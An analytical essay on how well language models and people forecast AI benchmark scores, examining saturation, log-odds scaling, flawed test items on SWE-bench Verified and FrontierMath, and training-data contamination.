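Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from a description of the test. They took 2,290 scores from tables in research papers and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. For each score, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the description from the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the benchmark. The description covered the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule, the prompt and anything that made the test difficult, but left out the benchmark's name and all results.

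For example, one description is of a test in which GPT-4 reads two short sentences and decides whether the second logically negates the first. The score is the percentage of true negations that GPT-4 finds, and the correct prediction is 72.8.

The collection has 767 scores from 2023–2024 and 1,523 from 2025, which is after GPT-5's training data ends. The table gives each predictor's mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its predictions and the actual scores.

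| Predictor | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open model | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error of 15 points is about a third smaller than the error from always guessing the average, but it is still large. AI Digest's survey medians for 2025 missed by about 10 points on four benchmarks, although respondents were predicting a year ahead. The comparison is rough, but the respondents had a big advantage because they knew the current record on each benchmark.

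Seven PhD students in machine learning and language processing each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions, spending two or three minutes on each. Their mean error was 19.6 points, slightly lower than the 21.7 from guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better than the students on the same items. The pilot was small, but it suggests that even specialists can't predict a model's score very well from a description of the test.

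Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors on tests scored by accuracy. In 34 cases, the prediction was too close to the score for random guessing. In another 32, the predictor underestimated how mistakes build up over a problem with many steps.

They also rewrote 50 descriptions to give between 2 and 20 answer options. The predicted score dropped by an average of 15.6 points as the number of options rose. The direction makes sense, but nobody ran the altered tests, so the predicted size of the drop could be wrong.

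### How a wrong score can give the right order

Suppose that a model scores 70% on part A of a test and 40% on part B, and that a predictor guesses 55% and 25%. Both guesses are 15 points too low, yet the predictor has the parts in the right order and even the right distance apart. If e is the actual score minus the predicted score ŷ, then

$$\hat y_A-\hat y_B=(y_A-y_B)-(e_A-e_B).$$

Any error that the two predictions share cancels out. The order is right as long as e_A − e_B is smaller than the gap between the real scores. Here the gap is 30 points, so even errors of 15 points in opposite directions would produce a tie at worst. If the real scores were 70% and 60%, guesses of 55% and 75% would also each be 15 points off, but they would put the scores in the wrong order.

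Park and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two scores was higher. Both scores came from the same paper and shared a benchmark, model, metric and prompting method, but covered different parts of the benchmark. Forecasts for such a pair probably share much of their error, for instance from misjudging how strict the scoring is. GPT-5 ordered the pairs correctly far more often than chance, and did better when the real gap was larger. It beat Qwen3-32B by nearly 20 percentage points at ordering, although their average errors in predicting scores differed by only 4 or 5 points. A user wouldn't know the real gap in advance, and so couldn't tell which comparisons to trust.

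One example uses word puzzles from a radio show. GPT-4o solved about 65% of the puzzles that callers answer live on air and 6% of the weekly challenges that listeners take home. The predictions were 68% and 14%. The predictor could read in the description that the live puzzles are easier, so the order was easy to get right, but predicting such a large gap is more impressive.

### Whether GPT-5 had already seen the scores

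GPT-5 might have memorized some of these results instead of estimating them. Park and colleagues checked 60 descriptions by hand and found one that failed to hide the benchmark's identity and none that revealed a score. With a sample this small, up to about 5% of all the descriptions could still reveal a score.

Indirect leaks of the score are harder to rule out. GPT-5-mini was given the actual score when writing each description so that it could tell which result to describe, and it may have listed more difficulties when the score was low. The checkers compared the descriptions with the papers, but the choice of which true statements to include can still hint at the score.

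The similar errors for 2023–2024 and 2025 are evidence against memory as the main explanation. However, 974 of the 2025 results came from older benchmarks, and GPT-5's training data may have included other models' scores on those. GPT-5's error was 15.1 points on the 549 results from papers that introduced a new benchmark and 14.7 points on the results from older benchmarks, so familiarity with a benchmark seems to have helped very little.

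In the best check, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from 52 new papers between 5 and 23 September 2025 and made predictions before outside search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. They discarded any prediction for which the search had found the paper itself. This was necessary because in an earlier trial GPT-5's built-in search had made about 70% of the source papers identifiable.

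GPT-5 can therefore roughly estimate scores it hasn't seen. But the scores it estimated were all for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which researchers had already tested on hundreds of benchmarks. Forecasters predicting next year's record don't have that many results for the model that will set it.

### Choosing between two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave language models descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, and the models had to predict which method scored higher on most of them. The results for both methods in a pair came from the same paper, which reduces differences in how researchers ran the tests. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method that appeared after 1 June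 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends.

GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time. After Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, its accuracy rose to 77%. The same training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the pairs probably don't contain an obvious clue that any model could learn.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. However, they presented each pair in both orders and marked the answer wrong if the model changed its choice, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%. Sensitivity to the order may have hidden some ability in GPT-4.1.

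For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 difficult pairs from that field. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each.

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, or 15.5 percentage points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the difference could be due to luck. The best experts' 60% overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on the same pairs. The experts also had no practice with feedback, whereas the system had learned from 6,000 answers. The result is stronger evidence that experts find the task hard than that language models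 are better at it.

Wen and colleagues next tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished research, which no model could have seen. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12. They don't report how often the new idea won, so a simple rule such as "always choose the existing method" might have done as well.

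The system may also rely partly on superficial features, which seem to account for some of its success but not most of it. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest differences between the ideas the system preferred and those it rejected, such as more complicated mathematics, and kept 289 for testing. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't.

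In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a particular benchmark. They made 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy after training on the task, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

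Several choices make this test easier than predicting new research. It leaves out pairs whose results differ by less than 0.8 standard deviations. The main training and test sets cover the same years, so the model could learn from work done at the same time as the test ideas. Many pairs compare results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided because the experiments may differ in other ways. Mule and colleagues report that the trained models' ability carried over to newer results outside language processing and to Wen and colleagues' pairs.

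Neither study predicts how much the better idea will raise the record, or when. But if experts can't tell which of two methods in their own field works better, knowing about promising methods may not help them much in forecasting a score.

### Forecasting future records

Nobody seems to have published a separate accuracy score for language models' forecasts of future benchmark records. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second half of 2024. She sorted the questions into seven subjects. The one closest to machine learning benchmarks is science and technology, which isn't limited to AI. The models' accuracy on that group, or on all 464 questions, doesn't measure how well they forecast benchmark scores.

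*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 17,429 questions about scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, including some leaderboard scores. Many are yes-or-no questions that either describe a real result or alter it so that the answer is no. One question was whether any public system would reach 90% on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark, by June 2025. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered yes, even with unrestricted web search, on the grounds that scores had already reached about 85% and were rising fast.

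Six language models answered about 59 yes-or-no questions labelled "AI Benchmarks" and were right 64% of the time on average, with individual results from 58% to 72%. This is weak evidence of skill, because the label may cover research papers about benchmarks as well as record scores, and always answering no would be right 57% of the time across the whole test. The group also had the highest average of any AI topic, and the highest average among many small groups is usually partly due to luck. On all the AI questions together, the models averaged 49.8% after a correction for any tendency to favour yes or no.

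Wu and colleagues also asked the models when future milestones would arrive. One question was when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, would reach 83%, up from 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May. All six models had predicted a later date, so they underestimated progress, as human forecasters often have.

One question can't establish a bias, and milestone questions that resolve within weeks are a skewed sample. They resolve that quickly only if progress is fast, while questions on which the models were too optimistic stay open longer. The same objection applies to Wu and colleagues' broader finding that the models predict scientific results too late, because their test included only results that had happened by March 2026 and left out those that took longer than expected.

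The models also forecast record scores on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), GPQA Diamond (a graduate-level science test) and MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU). Wu and colleagues haven't scored these forecasts.

| Benchmark | Record in April 2026 | Forecasts for October 2026 | Forecasts for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 59–68% | 62–74% |
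| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 68–75% | 73–82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 96.2–97.8% |
| MMMLU | 92.6% | 93.3–94.2% | 94.0–95.8% |

Some of the forecasts contradict each other. DeepSeek R1 predicted that the record on Humanity's Last Exam without tools would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, but a record can't fall. The same mistake occurs in 4 of the 24 forecast series, all from DeepSeek R1 or GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Each forecast is also a single number, so nobody can check whether the models' intervals would be too narrow.

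The forecasts for October 2026 are now due. Humanity's Last Exam will be the most useful test, because the records on GPQA Diamond and MMMLU were already so high that a forecast of no change would probably be close.

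## Whether saturation explains the errors

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. Scores tend to rise slowly at the bottom of the scale, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the ceiling. A forecaster who extends recent gains in a straight line will therefore forecast too low as scores enter the steep middle and too high as they approach the ceiling. Past forecasts have missed in both directions, so this explanation is worth testing.

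### Why a record stops rising

If the top score on a benchmark stays at 80% for six months, saturation is only one possible reason. Models may have stopped improving at that kind of task, in which case their scores on newer, harder tests of the same skill should stall too. Alternatively, a fifth of the items may have wrong answer keys or tests that reject correct work, which would cap scores at about 80%. In that case, correcting the items and rerunning the same models would raise their scores sharply.

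*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated if the scores of its top models are too close to tell apart, and saturated only if those scores are also near the ceiling. Scores on a benchmark that is stagnated but not saturated can start rising again when developers find a better training method. The two are hard to distinguish because reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare.

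### The log-odds scale

To separate the shape of the curve from the speed of progress, it helps to convert scores to log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

$$\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On a log-odds scale, a score of 50% is zero, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. If scores follow a logistic curve from 0% to 100% over time, they form a straight line on this scale. The same gain in units can be a different gain in percentage points, depending on the starting score. A gain of 2 units raises a score of 50% to about 88%, but a score of 88% to only about 98%.

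| Starting score | Score after a gain of 2 units | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 23 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |

A forecaster who expects each year's gain to repeat can be too low one year and too high the next, even when progress is steady. Suppose that a record score starts at 5% and gains 2 units of log-odds every year, rising to 28%, then 74%, then 95%. After the first year, the forecaster expects another 23 points and predicts 51%, which is 23 points too low. A year later, the forecaster expects another 46 points, which would take the score to 120%, and so predicts the maximum of 100%, which is 5 points too high.

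### MATH and MMLU

The shape of the curve alone does not explain the error in Hypermind's MATH forecast. The record was 6.9% when the contest opened in August 2021, at the flat bottom of the curve, and reached 50.3% the following June. Hypermind's median forecast of 12.7% implied a gain of 0.67 log-odds units, but the actual gain was 2.61, almost four times as much. To get the right answer, forecasters would have had to expect much faster progress as well as a steeper part of the curve.

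The next year's results support this, because they show that the jump in 2022 was unusually large. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the record rose from 50.3% to 69.6%, a gain of 0.82 units. If someone in August 2021 had known that pace and applied it to a logistic curve, they would have forecast about 12.8% for June 2022, practically the same as Hypermind's forecast.

The low starting point made the error look bigger. If the score had started at 90% instead of 6.9%, the same expected and actual progress would have produced a forecast of 94.6% and a result of 99.2%, an error of less than 5 points. The shape of the curve therefore helps explain why the error was 37.6 points, but not why forecasters were wrong about the speed of progress.

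Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so its log-odds need a small correction. With scores measured from that floor, forecasters expected a gain of about 0.4 log-odds units, and the actual gain was about 1.0. The MATH error was about 3.4 times the MMLU error in percentage points and 3.3 times in log-odds. If the errors differed mainly because of the two benchmarks' positions on the curve, converting to log-odds should have brought them closer together, but the ratio hardly changed.

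The 2023 MATH forecasts are a harder test of the saturation explanation, because the record score was then in the steep middle of the S-curve, where straight-line forecasts should be too low. Continuing the earlier pace in a straight line gave 85.1%, and continuing it in log-odds gives about 88%. The result was 69.6%, and both forecasts would still have been too high if the question's rules had allowed the method that scored about ten points more. Progress on MATH slowed that year while scores still had plenty of room to rise.

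### The errors on both scales

The table adds the survey forecasts for the end of 2025. The 2023 forecast is Steinhardt's, and the MMLU figures again allow for guessing.

| Benchmark | Record at forecast | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU, 2022 | about 50% | 57.1% | about 68% | about +11 | about +0.6 |
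| MATH, 2023 | 50.3% | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 | −0.17 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 62% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |

Most of the errors have the sign we would expect if saturation explained them. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld crossed the middle of the scale and exceeded their forecasts, while SWE-bench Verified started highest and fell short of its forecast. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified finished at nearly the same score, with errors in opposite directions. But a general tendency to underestimate language models would also produce the positive errors. Only forecasts made near a ceiling can distinguish the two explanations, and SWE-bench Verified is the one clear example here.

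The saturation explanation also depends on forecasters extending gains in a straight line, which respondents didn't do. Some of those who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified cited the steep part of the S-curve as their reason. They expected the record to reach the top of the curve sooner than it did.

The SWE-bench error is a little over half the OSWorld error in percentage points, but the two are almost the same size in the log-odds column. This is because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds when scores are near 100%.

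### How flawed tests could cap SWE-bench Verified

These calculations assume a ceiling of 100%. If the real ceiling of SWE-bench Verified was below 88%, no model could have reached the median forecast, and flawed items could account for the whole error.

Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a bug report that programmers later resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. It has to change the code so that two sets of hidden tests pass, one checking that the bug is fixed and the other that nothing else has broken.

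*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. If no model can pass those 82, the highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or about 84%.

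In 49 of the 82, the tests require details of the solution that nobody could know from the report. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests cover features that the report doesn't describe. The original fix for one of these dealt with three bugs in a mathematical function, but the model is given the report for only one. The remaining seven have other flaws.

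The scores from 2025 can show progress slowing down or speeding up, depending on the ceiling, which nobody had measured at the time of the forecasts. The best single-attempt score was 62% in December 2024 and 74.9% the following August. It reached 80.9% around the end of the year and was still there in February. With a ceiling of 100%, the monthly gain in log-odds was nearly a quarter smaller from August to February than from December to August. With a ceiling of 84%, which replaces 1 − p in the formula with 0.84 − p, it was over 40% larger.

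An earlier estimate put the ceiling higher, between 90% and 95%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the other unsolved problems were invalid at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid, or 10% if the rate extended to problems that only one or two of the entries had solved.

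Leniency is unlikely to explain the lower number, because Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as invalid to get an upper bound. A better explanation is that they started with problems nobody had solved. OpenAI started with a larger set, which could include flawed problems that models sometimes pass. If a model can pass a problem despite its flawed tests, the flaw doesn't lower the ceiling on reported scores.

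### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Models pass many of the flawed problems. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Epoch AI had counted 87% of the benchmark as solved by at least one model in its own runs. Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% over five trials, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

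Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is about 470 problems out of 500. Even if it solved all 418 problems outside the group OpenAI had identified as flawed, it must have passed about 52 of the 82 in that group. OpenAI had described the problems in that group as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person.

One possible reason is that a model can still pass a "flawed" test. A test that requires one function name rejects many correct solutions, but a model that imitates the project's naming habits will sometimes pick the required name. The engineers may also have judged some tests too harshly.

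The other possible reason is that the model had been trained on the answers. All 12 projects are public, with their fixes and release notes, and OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized some of this material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

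OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked the strongest cases for any hints from it. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential change in one fix from a fragment of the report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of another fix from little more than the problem's identification number. This is convincing evidence that all three had seen some of the benchmark. But OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each had memorised, so we can't tell from the probes how many points memorisation adds.

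Anthropic checked its result by having a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory. Mythos Preview kept its lead wherever Anthropic set the cutoff, and its pass rate stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. If the filter simply drops suspect problems from the count, the pass rate would barely change even with all 52 of the flawed problems Mythos Preview passed memorised, because dropping them would leave 418 passes out of 448, or 93.3%.

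OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, also shows why the share of flawed problems is a poor estimate of the ceiling. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would imply a ceiling of about 70%, but the record on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some flaws make a task easier, since a test that checks too little will accept an incomplete fix. Human reviewers found 34.1% of the tasks broken and named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The other faults affect about 25%, which suggests a ceiling of around 75%, still below the record.

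The ceiling doesn't explain why the SWE-bench Verified record stopped at 80.9%, below the forecast of 88%. The record passed 88% little more than three months after the deadline, and by then it had gained 1.29 units, more than in all of 2025. Because scores rose again so quickly, the benchmark had stagnated rather than saturated. If Mythos Preview relied heavily on memory, the highest score a model could reach without memorised solutions may still be near 84%. But the scores developers announce include memorised solutions too, and forecasters were predicting the announced record.

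Test conditions may also have held some scores down. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better after Epoch AI upgraded its tools and raised its limits on text length in February 2026. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the old error estimate of 5–10%.

### FrontierMath's hidden ceiling

Flawed problems held down scores on FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models could solve less than 70% of the problems in the easier tiers, even with more runs. It started with the 57% that models had solved at least once, then added about 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and another 6 for all other models. It allowed 10% for errors in the problems, which it considered cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard.

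To check for easy gains, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them. This could be because the problems were too hard or because their official answers were wrong.

Many of the answers were wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 version addressed errors in 42% of all problems and 43% of those in the easier tiers. Some corrections may have been minor, since the May notice had put the share of problems with fatal errors at about a third, but that is still more than three times the cautious allowance.

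The faulty problems also change the meaning of the survey's most accurate forecast, which was 40% against a result of 40.7%. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Respondents who believed this were in effect predicting that models would solve about 43% of the sound ones. If between a third and 43% of the problems had no attainable answer, models actually solved between 61% and 71% of the rest. The forecast was then too low by 0.7 to 1.2 units, similar to the error on Cybench. Forecasters may have underestimated both the models' ability and the number of faulty problems, and the two mistakes nearly cancelled.

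Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models much the same, as expected if a ceiling had been holding every model back. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the new version showed a significant increase in mathematical ability, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead. QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 problems, which leaves almost no room for scores to rise.

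Flawed items limited scores much more strictly on FrontierMath than on SWE-bench Verified. A model can pass a flawed SWE-bench Verified item by guessing a name or remembering a published fix. To pass a flawed FrontierMath item, it would have to produce the same wrong answer as the answer key, usually a large integer or a complicated expression, for a problem that isn't public.

### How long benchmarks last

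How often forecasters run into ceilings depends on how quickly models saturate benchmarks. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as an example of a long-lived benchmark. It was finished at the end of 2023, and he thinks models only really saturated it two years later. It outlasted even the arrival of reasoning models, which saturated several math tests at once.

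Benchmark designers also make forecasts, because they have to guess how hard the items must be for the benchmark to remain useful. They can underestimate progress even though they know their own test better than any outside forecaster. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, describes this problem with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release.

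Akhtar and colleagues have the broadest data, covering 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculate an index between 0 and 1:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are close together relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

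That count depends heavily on a choice about sample size. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a 500-item test on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth best 77%, the index is 0.94 ("very high") with the effective size of about 22 items, but 0.26 ("low") with all 500. When they repeated their analysis with the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' ranking hardly changed.

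The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all scored close to 30% would therefore count as saturated, even though it would be stagnated under Akhtar and colleagues' own definition. Their finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is better evidence that top models often score alike than that those models have run out of items to solve.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant. If benchmarks typically saturated within a year or two, almost all of the old ones should be saturated. Out-of-date leaderboards may partly explain why many aren't. If developers stop reporting scores on an old test, its top five will include weaker models with more widely spread results. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards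 omit new models.

They also report that keeping test items private doesn't prevent saturation, but they had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a sizable benefit. There is better evidence that larger tests stay useful for longer, which makes sense because more items reveal smaller differences between models.

When benchmarks saturate quickly, small errors in timing can cause large errors in forecast scores. Suppose the record score on a benchmark rises by 4 log-odds units a year, enough to go from 12% to 88%. A forecaster who expects a new model three months later than it arrives will be too low by 1 unit. If the forecast is 50%, the actual score will be 73%, an error of 23 points. If the forecast is 95%, the same mistake in timing causes an error of only 3 points. Forecasters can therefore look much more skilled on a nearly saturated benchmark than on one with scores near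 50%, even if they judge the pace of AI equally well on both.

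## Whether contamination explains the errors

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or their answers. A model that has memorized an answer can repeat it without being able to solve the problem, so its score overstates its ability. Contamination could therefore explain forecasts that were too low, including the 37.6-point error on MATH in 2022.

### Leaks, practice and tuning

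Two other ways of raising a score are easy to confuse with contamination. A developer can train a model on similar tasks, such as competition problems that aren't in the MATH test set. MATH comes with 7,500 training problems for this purpose. A developer can also tune a system to the benchmark, such as by building ten versions and keeping the one that scores best. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, compares this to overusing a validation set and warns that it can distort scores even when developers act in good faith.

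Testing models on new problems helps to separate the effects of practice on similar tasks, tuning, and having seen the answers. Practice should help about as much on new problems of the same kind as on the old ones, while the benefit of tuning may partly disappear and the benefit of having seen the answers disappears completely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a more direct sign of a leak, which is that a model writes out complete test items and their answers when these were not in its prompt.

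The MATH question ruled out only training on the test set, so forecasters should have expected models to train on many similar problems. A score raised by an unnoticed leak of the test set would still have counted.

### What the argument has to assume

The argument that contamination caused the forecast errors needs three premises:

1. Forecasters predicted the scores that models would get without having seen the test items.
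2. Contamination raised the published scores above that level.
3. The increase was about as large as the forecast error.

An obvious objection is that the questions asked for the published score, so a good forecaster would have allowed for some inflation. Let a be the score a model would get without leaks and c the number of points that leaks add. If the forecaster expected â and ĉ, then

$$\text{forecast error}=(a-\hat a)+(c-\hat c).$$

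Suppose a model would score 60% on a benchmark without leaks, and leaks raise its score to 68%. A forecaster predicted 58%, expecting a score of 55% without leaks and adding 3 points for them. The forecast is 10 points too low, but contamination accounts for only 5 of those points, because the forecaster allowed for 3 of the 8 points that leaks added. The other 5 come from underestimating the model's score without leaks.

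Forecasters who extrapolate past scores unintentionally allow for inflation from contamination, because those scores already include it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes progress on a benchmark diverge from progress in the underlying skill. They diverge only if the inflation changes over time. If leaks add 5 points to every year's scores, the trend stays the same.

Few forecasters wrote about contamination, so it's hard to know what they assumed about it. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey did expect companies to train specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and gave that as a reason for high forecasts. It's more plausible that forecasters didn't account for contamination on MATH in 2021, because the benchmark was only a few months old and the record of 6.9% was too low to suggest that scores were inflated.

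### How researchers measure inflation

The simplest method is to search the training data for test items, remove the matches from the test, and compare the scores before and after. Usually only the developer can do this. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small model for robots and other devices, reports that removing the matches changed the scores by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, and that some scores rose slightly. The model's developers searched for both overlapping text and similar meanings, but they have an interest in finding little inflation.

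Some audits report only how many items leaked, which can make the problem look larger than it is. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of GPT-3 that flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks, and an audit of Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. A leaked item raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. If 16% of the items leaked and the model would have solved 70% of those anyway, memorizing every leaked item would add about 5 points to its score.

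Outsiders can write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade school word problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. To match the difficulty, they copied the mix of solution lengths in GSM8K and discarded problems until the answers were of similar size. Given 15 minutes on each test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test was no harder.

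The worst models' accuracy fell by about 8% on the new problems, and several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at nearly every size. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K items word for word tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had memorized some of those items. But the best models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on both sets of problems.

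Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the leading developers filter their data more carefully or strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. In either case, contamination affects forecasts of record scores less than the average model's score suggests, because the strongest models set the records.

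Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, which leave the solution method intact, from hard ones, which make the original method fail. A model that had only memorized answers should fail after either kind of change. But the hard changes also make the problems more difficult, so a drop in score on those problems doesn't measure contamination.

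A fourth method compares models released before and after a test became public. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* applies it to the 2025 AIME, an American high school competition whose answers are whole numbers. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the problems. The test uses each model's score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, to predict its AIME score, and then checks whether the later models beat the prediction:

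$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{AIME})=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{MATH-500})+\gamma\,[\text{released after AIME}].$$

Here logit means log-odds, and a positive γ would suggest inflation. Across 90 results, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect is still possible. The test also can't detect inflation in MATH-500, because every model in the sample came out after that benchmark.

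### What Minerva had memorized

Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, is the most important case because its score produced the largest forecast error. If contamination explains the whole error, then without contamination Minerva would have scored the 12.7% that forecasters expected. To raise its score from there to 50.3%, it would have had to memorize the answers to about 43% of the test, or about 2,150 of the 5,000 problems. About three-quarters of its correct answers would then have depended on memorization.

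Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* and checked it for memorization in three ways. They ran the checks on a version with 62 billion parameters, which scored 43.4%, rather than on the 540-billion-parameter version that set the record.

The researchers first took the 100 MATH problems on which Minerva's repeated answers agreed most strongly, since it was most likely to have memorized those. A program compared these problems with the web pages in the mathematical training data, and the researchers read the 250 closest passages. Many came from homework help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. Some MATH problems appear elsewhere on the web. The search left out the scientific papers and general text that Minerva had also trained on.

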